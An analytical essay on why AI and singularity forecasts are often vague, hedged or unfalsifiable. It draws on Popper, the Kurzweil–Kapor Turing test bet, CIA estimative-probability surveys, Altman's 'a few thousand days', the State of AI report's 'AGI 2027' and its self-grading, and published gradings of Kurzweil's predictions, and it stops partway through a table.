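# Hedging and unfalsifiability in technology forecasts, including singularity predictions

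## What a forecast must state before it can be checked

Many AI forecasts name a year but still give the reader no way to find out whether they were right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls predictions about AI "as confident as they are diverse". It begins with the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that by 2000 machines would pass a test of human-like conversation 30% of the time. Many of the best-known predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as able as people across most intellectual work, or the singularity, a supposed period of extremely fast change brought on by machines more intelligent than people. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called an AI timeline.

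The trouble is easiest to see when what sounds like one prediction appears in four wordings:

- "AI may transform work."
- "AGI will arrive."
- "AGI by 2030."
- "There is a 30% probability that, before 1 January 2031, a single AI system will complete at least 450 of the 500 office assignments on a list published today, each to the standard of an average paid professional, as graded by three named examiners."

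The forecast "AI may transform work" rules out nothing, because "may" also allows for little or no change. Deleting "may" would not help much, since "transform" has no threshold and almost any change in office software could qualify.

The forecast "AGI will arrive" sounds bold, but it can't be proven wrong because it gives no date. Building an undisputed AGI would confirm it, but no number of years without AGI would contradict it.

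The forecast "AGI by 2030" can at least be proved wrong, but both of its terms are ambiguous. "By 2030" might mean before the year starts or before it ends, which is a large difference in a forecast this short. "AGI" is even less clear. Armstrong and colleagues define it as a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance, which leaves open which human it must match, at which tasks, and how reliably. Two careful people could examine the same machine at the deadline and disagree about whether it qualifies, and the forecaster could then choose whichever answer they preferred.

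The wording with the 500 assignments is dull, and narrower than what most people mean by AGI, but readers can check the forecast at the start of 2031 by seeing whether the examiners have passed 450 assignments.

### The parts and what goes missing with each

Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, that define what counts as the event, set a deadline, and name who decides whether it happened. A forecast must also state a probability.

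A forecast's date is of little use unless the forecast also defines the event. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil told a conference audience in 2005 that "By 2010 computers will disappear". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) pointed out that if chips inside phones and other gadgets count as disappearance, computers had already disappeared when he spoke. Armstrong and colleagues mention an author who predicted an "Omega point" for 2040, but a reader has to read the paper carefully to work out what would count as one and, more importantly, what wouldn't.

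If a forecast gives no probability, the reader cannot tell whether the forecaster is nearly certain or only leans slightly toward the outcome. Betting odds can supply part of this information. In August 2026 five people agreed to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on whether US real GDP per capita (output per person, adjusted for inflation) will grow by at least 15% within a single year, measured against its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on yes, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 on no. Each dollar staked on yes gains four dollars with probability *p* and is lost with probability 1 − *p*, so the bet breaks even when 4*p* = 1 − *p*, or *p* = 20%. Anyone who took the yes side to make money presumably puts the chance above 20%, but the reader can't tell from the odds how far above.

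Forecasters usually summarize AI timelines with a median date, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median doesn't show how widely a forecaster's probability is spread across other dates. Someone who feels sure of the mid-2030s and someone who would not be surprised by either 2028 or 2090 can both give a median of 2035.

When nobody has named a judge, the forecaster usually ends up grading the forecast from memory, with an interest in the result. A public record helps here too. According to a Wired article on a project to register long-term bets, people tend to remember only the tiny fraction of forecasts that came true, when the forecasters want the credit.

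### Popper on what a claim forbids

The demand that a claim rule something out comes from the philosophy of science. In *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) described a question that had occupied him since 1919, which was when a theory should count as scientific. He answered that it must be falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable event would refute it. The website Conversational Leadership's *Science as Falsification* reproduces his conclusions, and several apply directly to forecasts. Confirmations are easy to find for nearly every theory if one looks for them, so they should count only when they come from risky predictions, where someone without the theory would have expected a different result. A good theory also forbids certain things from happening, and "The more a theory forbids, the better it is."

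Popper argued that the more content a claim has, the less probable it is. If claim A entails claim B, then B is true whenever A is, so P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, a forecaster might give 90% to AGI arriving eventually, 40% to AGI by 2040, 15% to AGI by 2030, and 4% to AGI by 2030 from one particular company. Each claim after the first entails the one before it and is less probable. A high chance of being right is therefore not a merit in a forecast by itself, and a long list of correct predictions means little until one knows how much each prediction ruled out.

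Armstrong and colleagues find the same trade-off when they try to extract falsifiable predictions from sweeping arguments about AI. They note that clarifying a claim tends to make it weaker and more likely to be true. For example, the researcher Bruce Edmonds uses mathematical results known as "no free lunch" theorems to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Once clarified, this argument is compatible with a program that beats any human in any situation a human would ever meet. It therefore hardly constrains the future, although it seems at first to rule out AGI.

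An unfalsifiable forecast such as "AGI will arrive" may be true and well worth arguing about, but it can't give its author a track record. Falsifiability is not a test of truth or meaning, and Armstrong and colleagues say explicitly that they restrict themselves to falsifiable statements as a choice of focus.

Probabilities fit Popper's scheme awkwardly. A forecast of 30% rules out neither outcome, so a single outcome cannot refute it. Readers can, however, test a series of forecasts for calibration by checking, for example, whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If someone gives 70% to each of a hundred independent events and only forty happen, the result is more than six standard deviations below the expected seventy, which is strong enough evidence to reject the forecasts. Readers cannot apply this test to a single forecast about the singularity.

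### Vague, hedged, unfalsifiable, not yet tested

Critics of technology forecasts often use these terms interchangeably. All but the last describe faults, and each fault has a different remedy.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Competent judges who agree on the facts can disagree on whether it came true | "AGI by 2030" | A definition and a judge |
| Hedged | Something in the forecast lowers the cost of being wrong | "AI may transform work" | Depends on the kind of hedge |
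| Unfalsifiable | Compatible with every outcome anyone could observe | "AGI will arrive" | A deadline |
| Not yet tested | Clear terms, but the date lies ahead | 15% US growth in one year by the end of 2033 | Waiting |

A vague forecast can still be proved wrong. If no machine could hold a conversation in 2030, "AGI by 2030" would be false under every proposed definition of AGI. The vagueness matters only when machines meet some definitions but not others, which tends to be what happens. An untested forecast can also be falsifiable, as a precise forecast for 2045 is even though nobody can check it until then.

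"Hedged" needs more care because the word has three senses. In ordinary writing it refers to softening words such as "may", "could" and "perhaps", which leave the reader to guess at a number. In a second use, borrowed from finance, to hedge is to spread one's belief over several outcomes: 10% for AGI before 2030, 40% for the 2030s, 50% for later or never. That may be nothing more than an accurate report of how little the forecaster knows. Meteorologists who grade weather forecasts have given the word a third sense, in which a forecaster believes one thing and reports another to protect a score. Someone who privately thinks an event 80% likely might publish 50% because nobody gets blamed for a miss at 50%. (Scoring rules, the formulas that grade a stated probability once the outcome is known, differ in whether they reward this.)

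Readers can see softening words in a forecast, but they can't tell whether someone who publishes a probability of 50% is really torn or is hiding a belief of 80%. It would be unfair to infer misreporting from a wide range.

### A forecast with written rules: the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor placed a bet on Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation site that records long-term wagers. Kapor's proposition, recorded in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), is "By 2029 no computer - or "machine intelligence" - will have passed the Turing Test." The $20,000 stakes go to the winner's chosen charity. Long Bets accepts only even odds and allows no partial wins, on the theory that a win-or-lose outcome forces clear terms. But a bet at even odds shows only whether each man put the probability above or below 50%.

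The Turing test has a machine and some people converse by text with judges, who try to pick out the machine. Turing left much of it open, including how long the questioning lasts and how sophisticated the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, therefore set out rules, prepared in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his designee, Kapor or his, and a third member whom those two choose. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours by text message, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The computer must then clear two hurdles:

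- At least two of the three judges give the verdict that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two foils.

Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 1, giving it a median of 2. If the foils' medians are 4, 3 and 1, the computer has matched or beaten only one of them and fails, even if two judges took it for a person. The ranking seems intended to exclude a machine that passes as human but is less convincing than the humans beside it. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. That deadline also removes the ambiguity in "by 2029".

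These terms are unusually careful for a technology forecast, but they still leave a good deal to people's discretion. The committee picks the judges using its "best judgment", and no rule sets their qualifications, even though Kurzweil's argument assumes a competent judge and Kapor writes of a smart one bent on exposing the machine. Each session must include at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass, or whether a judge must label exactly one candidate a machine or may call all four human. Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machine intelligence, "whether used externally" or through implants. That clause probably seemed remote from everyday life in 2002, but read literally, it might now exclude anyone who works with a chatbot. The two men can also agree to amend the rules if they find them inconsistent, infeasible,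 contrary to Turing's intent or simply "unfair".

As of October 2026 the bet appears to be open, with no announced result and more than three years to run. In 2014 the organisers of a competition claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, though not the one set out in the bet. Kurzweil found the program lacking, even though he stood to gain from agreeing, and according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) he expected a long period of dubious claims.

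UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* has since made a much stronger claim. It describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which an interrogator chatted with one person and one language model and had to choose the human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when they had not. The conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication, whereas the bet calls for two hours per candidate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objected that fooling ordinary participants does not show that a machine could fool a trained judge. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reports that people still disagree about whether language models have passed.

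Under the one-sentence version of the bet, Kurzweil and Kapor might by now be arguing over who had won. The written rules make clear that the San Diego result doesn't settle it. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on this exact wager, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), on which 524 forecasters have put the chance of a pass at 85%. On a related question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was 11 April 2029, less than nine months before Kurzweil's deadline. Anyone forecasting the bet has to estimate both what machines will be able to do by the deadline and what sort of judges the committee will choose.

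## Vague words and undefined events

Kurzweil and Kapor wrote detailed rules for one event and still left gaps. Most people who forecast AI write no rules, and the public reads their forecasts as a sentence or two in the press. In a typical example, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) summarizes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by researchers at the AI Futures Project, as concluding that by 2027 it would be "plausible" for AI systems to surpass human cognitive performance "across a meaningful range of tasks". The article equates this with AGI.

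The year is clear enough, but "plausible" could mean 10% or 60%. Software has beaten people at chess and arithmetic for decades, so whether the event has happened depends on what makes a range of tasks "meaningful". The article's next paragraph refers to this plausible event as "that prophesied AGI moment".

A forecaster can be vague about how likely an event is, what the event is, or when it will happen. Making one of these precise does little to clarify the other two. For example, nobody could grade a forecast of "70% for AGI soon", despite its precise probability, because "AGI" and "soon" are undefined.

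### "A serious possibility"

The standard example of a vague likelihood comes from American intelligence. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that it could not determine which course the Kremlin was likely to take, but that an invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office, tells the story in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*. He took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. His colleagues on the Board of National Estimates put it between 20% and 80%, according to a Harvard Business Review article by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

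People who wrote such estimates for a living disagreed about whether this one meant an attack was unlikely or probable. No attack came in 1951, which counts somewhat against a forecast of 80%, barely against one of 20%, and not at all against "a serious possibility".

Kent thought vague wording was more than carelessness. In a passage reproduced on News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, he wrote that estimators, perhaps subconsciously, choose an expression that seems to convey a definite meaning but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". His remedy was to use numbers.

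A later survey, the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, covered many more such expressions. Intelligence analysts and people on the policy side, who read what analysts write, gave the odds that each expression suggested to them. The results list the most frequent answer in each group and the share of the group that agreed to within ten points. Five of the expressions show the pattern:

| Expression | Analysts: most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy side: most frequent answer | Policy side within 10 points |
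|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might | 50 | 66% | 50 | 59% |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 50 | 56% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Believe | 70 | 55% | 70 | 54% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 70 | 55% |

The figures for "could" and "might" matter most for technology forecasts, which use both words often. A forecaster who writes that AGI "could" arrive by 2030 may mean only that nobody can rule it out, which is consistent with a probability of 2%. The most common reading in the survey was 50%, though some analysts who chose it may have meant "no idea" rather than even odds, and the table doesn't distinguish the two. Four in ten analysts chose a number more than ten points away from the most common answer. Analysts agreed less about "serious possibility", with about half falling outside the ten-point band, and the typical policy reader gave the phrase a probability ten points higher than the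 typical analyst did.

These people worked with such language for a living. Readers of a technology column probably wouldn't agree more closely, although the survey can't confirm that.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, objects in *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner, that this kind of wording can be reinterpreted after the fact. Because "a fair chance" has no fixed meaning, a forecaster who used the phrase can say, without lying, that it meant well over 50% if the event happens and well under 50% if it doesn't.

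People who grade old forecasts quickly find that some are too vague to score. The programmer Dan Luu compared the predictions of well-known futurists with what later happened. Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%, but gives the trend-watcher John Naisbitt no percentage because Naisbitt's predictions were too vague. Luu says most of Alvin Toffler's predictions were also too vague to score.

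A grader has no good way to score "X may happen". If the grader marks it correct whatever the outcome, anyone can get a perfect record by adding "may" to every prediction. If the grader marks it wrong when X doesn't happen, the futurist is penalized for a claim they didn't make. The reasonable choice is to leave such statements out, but then the score covers only the futurist's bold statements, and a percentage like Kaku's depends on which sentences the grader counted as predictions.

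### "A few thousand days"

"Soon" has no agreed length, and "within a generation" might mean twenty years or thirty-five. A date can also be vague even when it includes a number. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a well-known example in *The Intelligence Age*, a blog post dated 23 September 2024. His sentence begins "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", continues with "it may take longer", and ends with "I’m confident we’ll get there". Fox Business quotes it in full in *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*.

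"A few thousand" could be anything from 2,000 to 9,000. Counting from the date of the post:

| Days | Date reached |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 |
| 9,000 | 15 May 2049 |

Most people who say "a few thousand days" probably mean three to five thousand, not nine thousand. That narrower reading still runs from late 2032 to the middle of 2038. The full range, from two to nine thousand days, is a little over 19 years wide. "Between five and 25 years" would have conveyed roughly the same range, but people usually count in days when something is close, and the exclamation mark also suggests a date earlier than 2049.

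The qualifiers remove any deadline the number had set. "It is possible" means that Altman hasn't promised superintelligence within the period, however long the period is, and "it may take longer" means that 2049 isn't a limit. He is confident that we'll get there, but he gives no date for that. If superintelligence arrives in 2034, the sentence will look prescient. If it arrives in 2070, that will fit "it may take longer", and if it hasn't arrived by 2150, we may still get there. Short of a proof that superintelligence is impossible, it's hard to think of an observation that would contradict him. The sentence is therefore unfalsifiable in the previous section's sense, even though it contains a number of days.

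News sites turned Altman's "a few thousand days" into firmer forecasts that differed from one another. OODA Loop reported Altman as suggesting that superintelligence could emerge within the next decade, which caps "a few thousand" at about 3,650. Slashdot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Anticipates Superintelligence In 'a Few Thousand Days'* (2024) noted that a thousand days is roughly 2.7 years and called this much sooner than the five years that most experts give. But Altman wrote "a few thousand", and even two thousand days is about five and a half years, which is later than the experts' estimate. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) reported him as saying that the world "will have" superintelligence in a few thousand days, though it added that he admitted it might take "a tad longer".

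Altman didn't write those summaries, and someone who was honestly unsure might write such a sentence, including "it may take longer." But readers can't tell from the sentence how unsure he is. A forecast such as "a 20% chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2037" (the figures are invented) would admit as much doubt in fewer words, and in 2037 people could check it against what had happened.

It would still leave "superintelligence" undefined. Slashdot quotes an earlier OpenAI description, AI that is "vastly smarter than humans", which specifies no threshold.

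An undefined event can also make a forecast's date vague. *AI in 2026* (Das, Shinde and Aryan, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI to "start to emerge in the next five to 10 years". The range of years is explicit, but nobody has a test for when something has started to emerge. Someone who thinks AGI started to emerge in 2023 and someone still waiting for it in 2035 could both find support in those words.

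### "AGI 2027"

The shortest recent example is "AGI 2027," the full text of the last of nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The investor Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital publishes the report, a survey of AI, every autumn and ends it with predictions for the following twelve months. The latest edition came out on 8 October 2026.

"AGI 2027" falls well short of the standard Benaich's team has set for itself. In a public audit of the team's record, State of AI Report (2026) describes every prediction as checkable within about a year, with "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". "AGI 2027" names an event without defining it and has no threshold. Its deadline is also less clear than it looks, because the team plans to assess the nine forecasts in its 2027 edition, and if that edition also appears in October, the assessment will be due before the year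 ends.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary whose title asks whether anyone will be able to grade the prediction, sorts all nine by how easily an outsider could check them from public sources:

- Four are easy, because a card network's rule, a regulator's finding, a state law or a product launch leaves a public record.
- Two are of middling difficulty, since an AI-led theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or an agent that copies itself and outlives its original, might never come to light.
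- Two are hard because the measure is open. One of these is that an autonomous AI team "beats" human-led research, and Lee asks who decides what counts as winning.
- "AGI 2027" is the only one that Lee calls impossible to grade. Some people will say at the deadline that AGI is already here and others that it is far off, and neither side will be able to prove the other wrong.

Unlike the other predictions, the theft of model weights is defined fairly exactly, and it is hard to verify only because the evidence may stay hidden. People would still dispute whether AGI had arrived even if all the evidence were public, because the term is poorly defined.

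Readers supply their own definitions. In Hong Kong, etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* reported that the State of AI team had predicted, in a very definite tone, AGI that surpasses the broad intelligence of humans, but the prediction doesn't include that description of AGI. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, forecasts that "We won’t get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)". Benaich and Marcus could both claim to have been right, despite their apparently opposite forecasts, if they mean different things by "AGI".

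### One system, two verdicts

Published definitions of AGI differ enough for this to be a practical worry. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term loosely. They write that they have no "overly precise definition in mind" and mean AI that "can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of different tasks". The definition used for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, is strict. According to Lee, a system counts as AGI if it outperforms experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

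A system that drafted contracts, wrote software and summarized research about as well as an ordinary professional would be AGI under Fisher and Severini's wording, because it would match human intelligence across a range of tasks. It would not be close to AGI under the panel's wording, because an ordinary professional falls well short of the top tenth.

If the system improved until it beat the top tenth of experts on 92% of non-physical work, but cost eight times as much as a person, it would still fail the panel's test, this time because of its price. If the price halved the next year, it would pass with the same abilities. The definition seems designed to pick out systems that would change how people work, so its dependence on price isn't a defect. But anyone who uses it is forecasting the cost of computing as well as the progress of AI.

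Das and colleagues also quote the researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose test is whether a system is an entity that you'd "prefer to hire over a person for an arbitrary job". He thinks ten years would be a very optimistic timeline for such a system, and he lists sensors and actuators for the physical world among the work that remains. So a system could satisfy the expert panel and fail Karpathy's test because it can't do physical work such as fixing a boiler.

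This is why one can't tell who is more optimistic just by comparing AGI dates, such as Karpathy's decade, the expert panel's much later median and Benaich's 2027. Lee makes the same point about the 23 years between Benaich's date and the panel's. The gap reflects disagreement about both how fast AI will improve and what "AGI" means, and nobody can say how much each contributes without a definition from Benaich.

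### How the State of AI team grades itself

The team has to grade "AGI 2027", and its earlier grades give an idea of how it might do so. In the 2026 report, it graded the ten predictions it made in 2025.

| Prediction made in 2025, shortened | Grade | What the grade turned on |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab overtakes US labs on a major leaderboard | Hit | The model Kimi K3 led one board, for web development, in July |
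| A major lab returns to open models to win over the US administration | Hit | Poolside and NVIDIA released open models; major labs supported the idea |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | Several groups reported discoveries, without broad agreement on their significance |
| A film made with significant use of AI wins major audience praise and sparks a backlash | Partial | A short film won a public vote and met a backlash; broad acclaim was not established |
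| Opposition to data centers sways some 2026 elections | Partial | The November elections had not yet taken place |
| An attack using deepfakes or agents triggers the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | Partial | AI risks reached the UN Security Council, but no attack-triggered emergency debate was established |
| Trump orders a ban on state AI laws and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial | An order targeted state laws; no such ruling followed |
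| A major retailer gets over 5% of online sales through AI agents, and advertising spending on agents hits $5 billion | Miss | Neither threshold was established |
| A generative video game becomes the year's most-watched title on Twitch | Miss | None was in the top five |
| "AI neutrality" emerges as a foreign policy doctrine | Miss | Discussion, but no doctrine |

The total is two hits, five partials and three misses. The team defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. It gives partials half credit, which makes the year's score 45%. The score would be 20% if only full hits counted.

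The team graded five predictions as partial, for several reasons. The predictions about a discovery and a film used the words "meaningful" and "major" without setting a threshold. The prediction about data centers had not yet been tested when the team graded it. The other two described fairly definite events, an emergency debate after an attack and a Supreme Court ruling, but neither had happened by publication, so a strict judge would call them misses.

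Vague wording probably also helped one of the predictions judged correct. The prediction about open models includes a motive, to win over the administration, but the published justification contains no evidence about anyone's motive.

Some of the older grades have the same feature. In 2021 the team predicted that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion. Its value was about $165 billion when the team graded the prediction, which had clearly failed. The team also predicted, less precisely, that DeepMind would release "a major research breakthrough in the physical sciences". It counted this as a hit because of three papers in mathematics and materials science, though mathematics isn't usually considered a physical science and no rule defined how big a "major" breakthrough had to be. The graders wrote that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate" a 2018 prediction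 that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion.

In the audit, the team promises that it never edits the original wording after publication. But according to a note on the scorecard, the 2024 report broadened a 2023 prediction about a large AI company and a maker of chips for running trained models to "acquires or builds". The broadened version counts as a hit.

Benaich's team publishes the wording, grade and reason for each of its 69 graded predictions, which is rare and lets outsiders check them. The team counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a score of 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. It warns readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion" because it does the grading itself. Five of the 13 partials come from the latest year, and no earlier year had more than two. The predictions may have become vaguer, or the graders more reluctant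 to award a full hit.

Lee thinks the failed prediction about shopping by AI agents was the year's most useful result, and that seems right. Agents did buy things for people, so a prediction that they would be "widely used" for shopping would probably have earned at least partial credit. The prediction failed because it set a 5% threshold, and readers could learn from this that the practice was real but still small.

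Given this record, "AGI 2027" looks likely to be rated partial, unless progress stalls or the team settles on a definition first. There will be impressive results to cite but no agreement that they amount to AGI, roughly as happened with the prediction about a meaningful discovery. The team writes in the audit that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", which is hard to reconcile with its own last prediction.

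### The case for loose wording

Lee first defends Benaich by arguing that "AGI 2027" is closer to a declaration than a measurement, since 2027 will be the report's tenth anniversary, and so shouldn't be scored. This is less convincing because the prediction belongs to a numbered series that the team has promised to grade. Lee's better defense is that nobody agrees on what AGI is, and the definition largely determines the date, which ranges from decades away under a strict definition to already past under a loose enough one. Leaving the term open might therefore be more honest.

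Vagueness is sometimes reasonable, because concepts at an early stage often don't have sharp edges. Someone who predicted in 1970 that people would one day carry computers in their pockets could not have specified the screen or the operating system, and trying to would have made the prediction less accurate. Fisher and Severini can use a loose definition because they are studying why people disagree about AI's effect on society, and a cost limit or a percentile would not help with that. Luu's results also include an example in favor of loose predictions. The time frames that Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other early Microsoft leaders gave were too vague to score, but Luu credits them with "uncanny accuracy" in their general vision of the future. This is one reader's impression, without a measured accuracy rate, but anyone who ignored all unscoreable predictions would have missed theirs.

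Exact criteria can also mislead, because a system can meet one without having the ability it was meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs, and a fix counts if it passes the tests. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), which covers a Dubai publication with nearly the same name as Benaich's, reports that AI agents now fix 96% of the bugs. It adds that software maintainers who reviewed passing AI fixes for the research organization METR would have rejected about half. If the same share held across the whole benchmark, about 48% of the bugs would have acceptable fixes. A forecaster who wrote at the start of 2025 that AI would pass 90% of SWE-bench Verified before the end of 2026 would have made a precise, falsifiable and correct prediction. But its success would have misled readers who took it to mean that AI would soon do a maintainer's job.

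Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, observes that models now approach the maximum score within months on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years. A forecast tied to a benchmark can therefore come true long before models have the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. He also describes a controlled study in which one model, GLM-5.1, raised its success rate on 100 SWE-bench tasks from 52.5% to 65.5% when researchers changed only its tools, context and feedback. A forecast that the model would reach 60% would have been false under the first setup and true under the second, so even a forecast with a numerical threshold is not fully defined unless it also specifies the setup.

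The forecast "AGI 2027" can't be checked without a definition of AGI. If the date depends on the definition, a forecaster can give several definitions with a date for each. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did something like this on a podcast in 2023, according to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Asked when AI would reach roughly human level, he answered "It depends on the thresholds". He then picked one, a model that seems like a generally well-educated person even after an hour or so of conversation, and said that it could happen in two or three years. The word "could" hedges this forecast, and somebody would still have to judge the conversation, but people who disagree about whether it came true by 2026 would at least be applying the same test.

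## How the same predictions get different grades

Kurzweil has published an unusual number of predictions with dates, and several people have graded them. His date for the singularity, 2045, is too far off to check, so admirers and critics argue from his shorter-term forecasts, especially those in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book that describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. Published grades range from 7% to 94% correct, though some graders used different lists of predictions.

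### Six counts of one forecaster

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov named seven of the book's predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil answered that the book contained 108 predictions, and IEEE Spectrum printed his tally. He considered 89 "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102. He called three partially correct, two about ten years off, and one, which he said was tongue in cheek, just wrong.

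Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, later cited a larger count of 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s. In the passage Luu quotes, Diamandis counts 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 127.

Stuart Armstrong was not satisfied with the accuracy ratings he found online, so he organized his own. He took 172 statements about 2009 from the book and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Nine people returned 531 verdicts, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group came from Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points, and 30% of its verdicts were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false.

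According to a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, the first nine graders assessed the statements in random order and were told to judge each one independently of the others. The Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to grade and weren't given that instruction. These differences, rather than a harsher view of Kurzweil, may explain some of the gap between 42% and 30%.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions about 2019, this time with 105 statements and 34 assessors. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the distribution of verdicts: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% impossible to decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. (Rounding brings the total to 101%.)

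The assessors agreed moderately well. If "true" is 1 and "false" is 5, the standard deviation of the verdicts on a statement is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when half say true and half say false. The average over the 105 statements was 0.97, or about one step on the scale. Assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. One was that an "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available and fully convincing. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computation was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue".

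Luu points out that 12% of the verdicts on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were "true", which doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions came true. If those verdicts had been spread evenly, about four of the 34 assessors would have judged each prediction true, and no prediction would have come close to being accepted. Luu instead averaged the verdicts on each of the 105 predictions and found that three averages round to "true" and 32 to "false".

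Averaging the assessors' grades makes it hard for a prediction to count as "true". If 29 assessors mark a prediction true and five mark it false, the average is about 1.6, which does not round to "true". Six predictions have a median verdict of "true", and for 14 of them "true" was the most common verdict. The same grades therefore give a share of plainly true predictions of 3% by average, 6% by median or 13% by most common verdict.

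Luu's figure of 7% for Kurzweil comes from a different list. Diamandis had linked to Wikipedia's page of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu retrieved the page as it stood at the time and graded each prediction, finding four of 59 right. Luu left out items that seemed undefined, and says that including the arguable ones would raise the score to seven of 62, or 11%.

| Grader | Predictions graded | Right | Wrong |
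|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil's later count | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% | 57% |
| Assessors in 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 items for 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

In this table "right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", which Luu's grading has no equivalent for.

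Kurzweil's first count and the two volunteer counts cover the same book and target year, so the gap between 94% and 42% or 30% reflects a disagreement about how to grade. The fall from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019 is also informative, since both counts used the same book and scale, though different assessors. Luu's 7% can't be compared directly with the other figures, because Wikipedia's editors chose the items Luu graded, took them from more than one book, and shortened Kurzweil's wording. But we can compare how Luu and Kurzweil treated individual predictions that both graded.

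### One passage under two sets of rules

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, wrote the IEEE Spectrum critique. He quotes Kurzweil's description of personal computers in 2009, which contains at least six claims. Suppose a strict grader counts something as a computer only if its owner would call it one, and takes "commonly" and "typically" to describe most people. A lenient grader counts anything with a microprocessor and is satisfied if some people have it. Working from the gadgets that Rennie mentions, they might mark the passage like this:

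| Claim about 2009 | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| People mainly use portable computers | True | True |
| These are much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of 1999 | True | True |
| Personal computers come in many sizes and shapes | True | True |
| They are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry | False | True, if a phone or music player is a "body ornament" |
| People typically have at least a dozen on and around their bodies | False | True, for someone whose phone, earpiece, cards and keys hold enough chips |
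| A network links the computers on a person's body | False | True, since a phone connects to a wireless earpiece |

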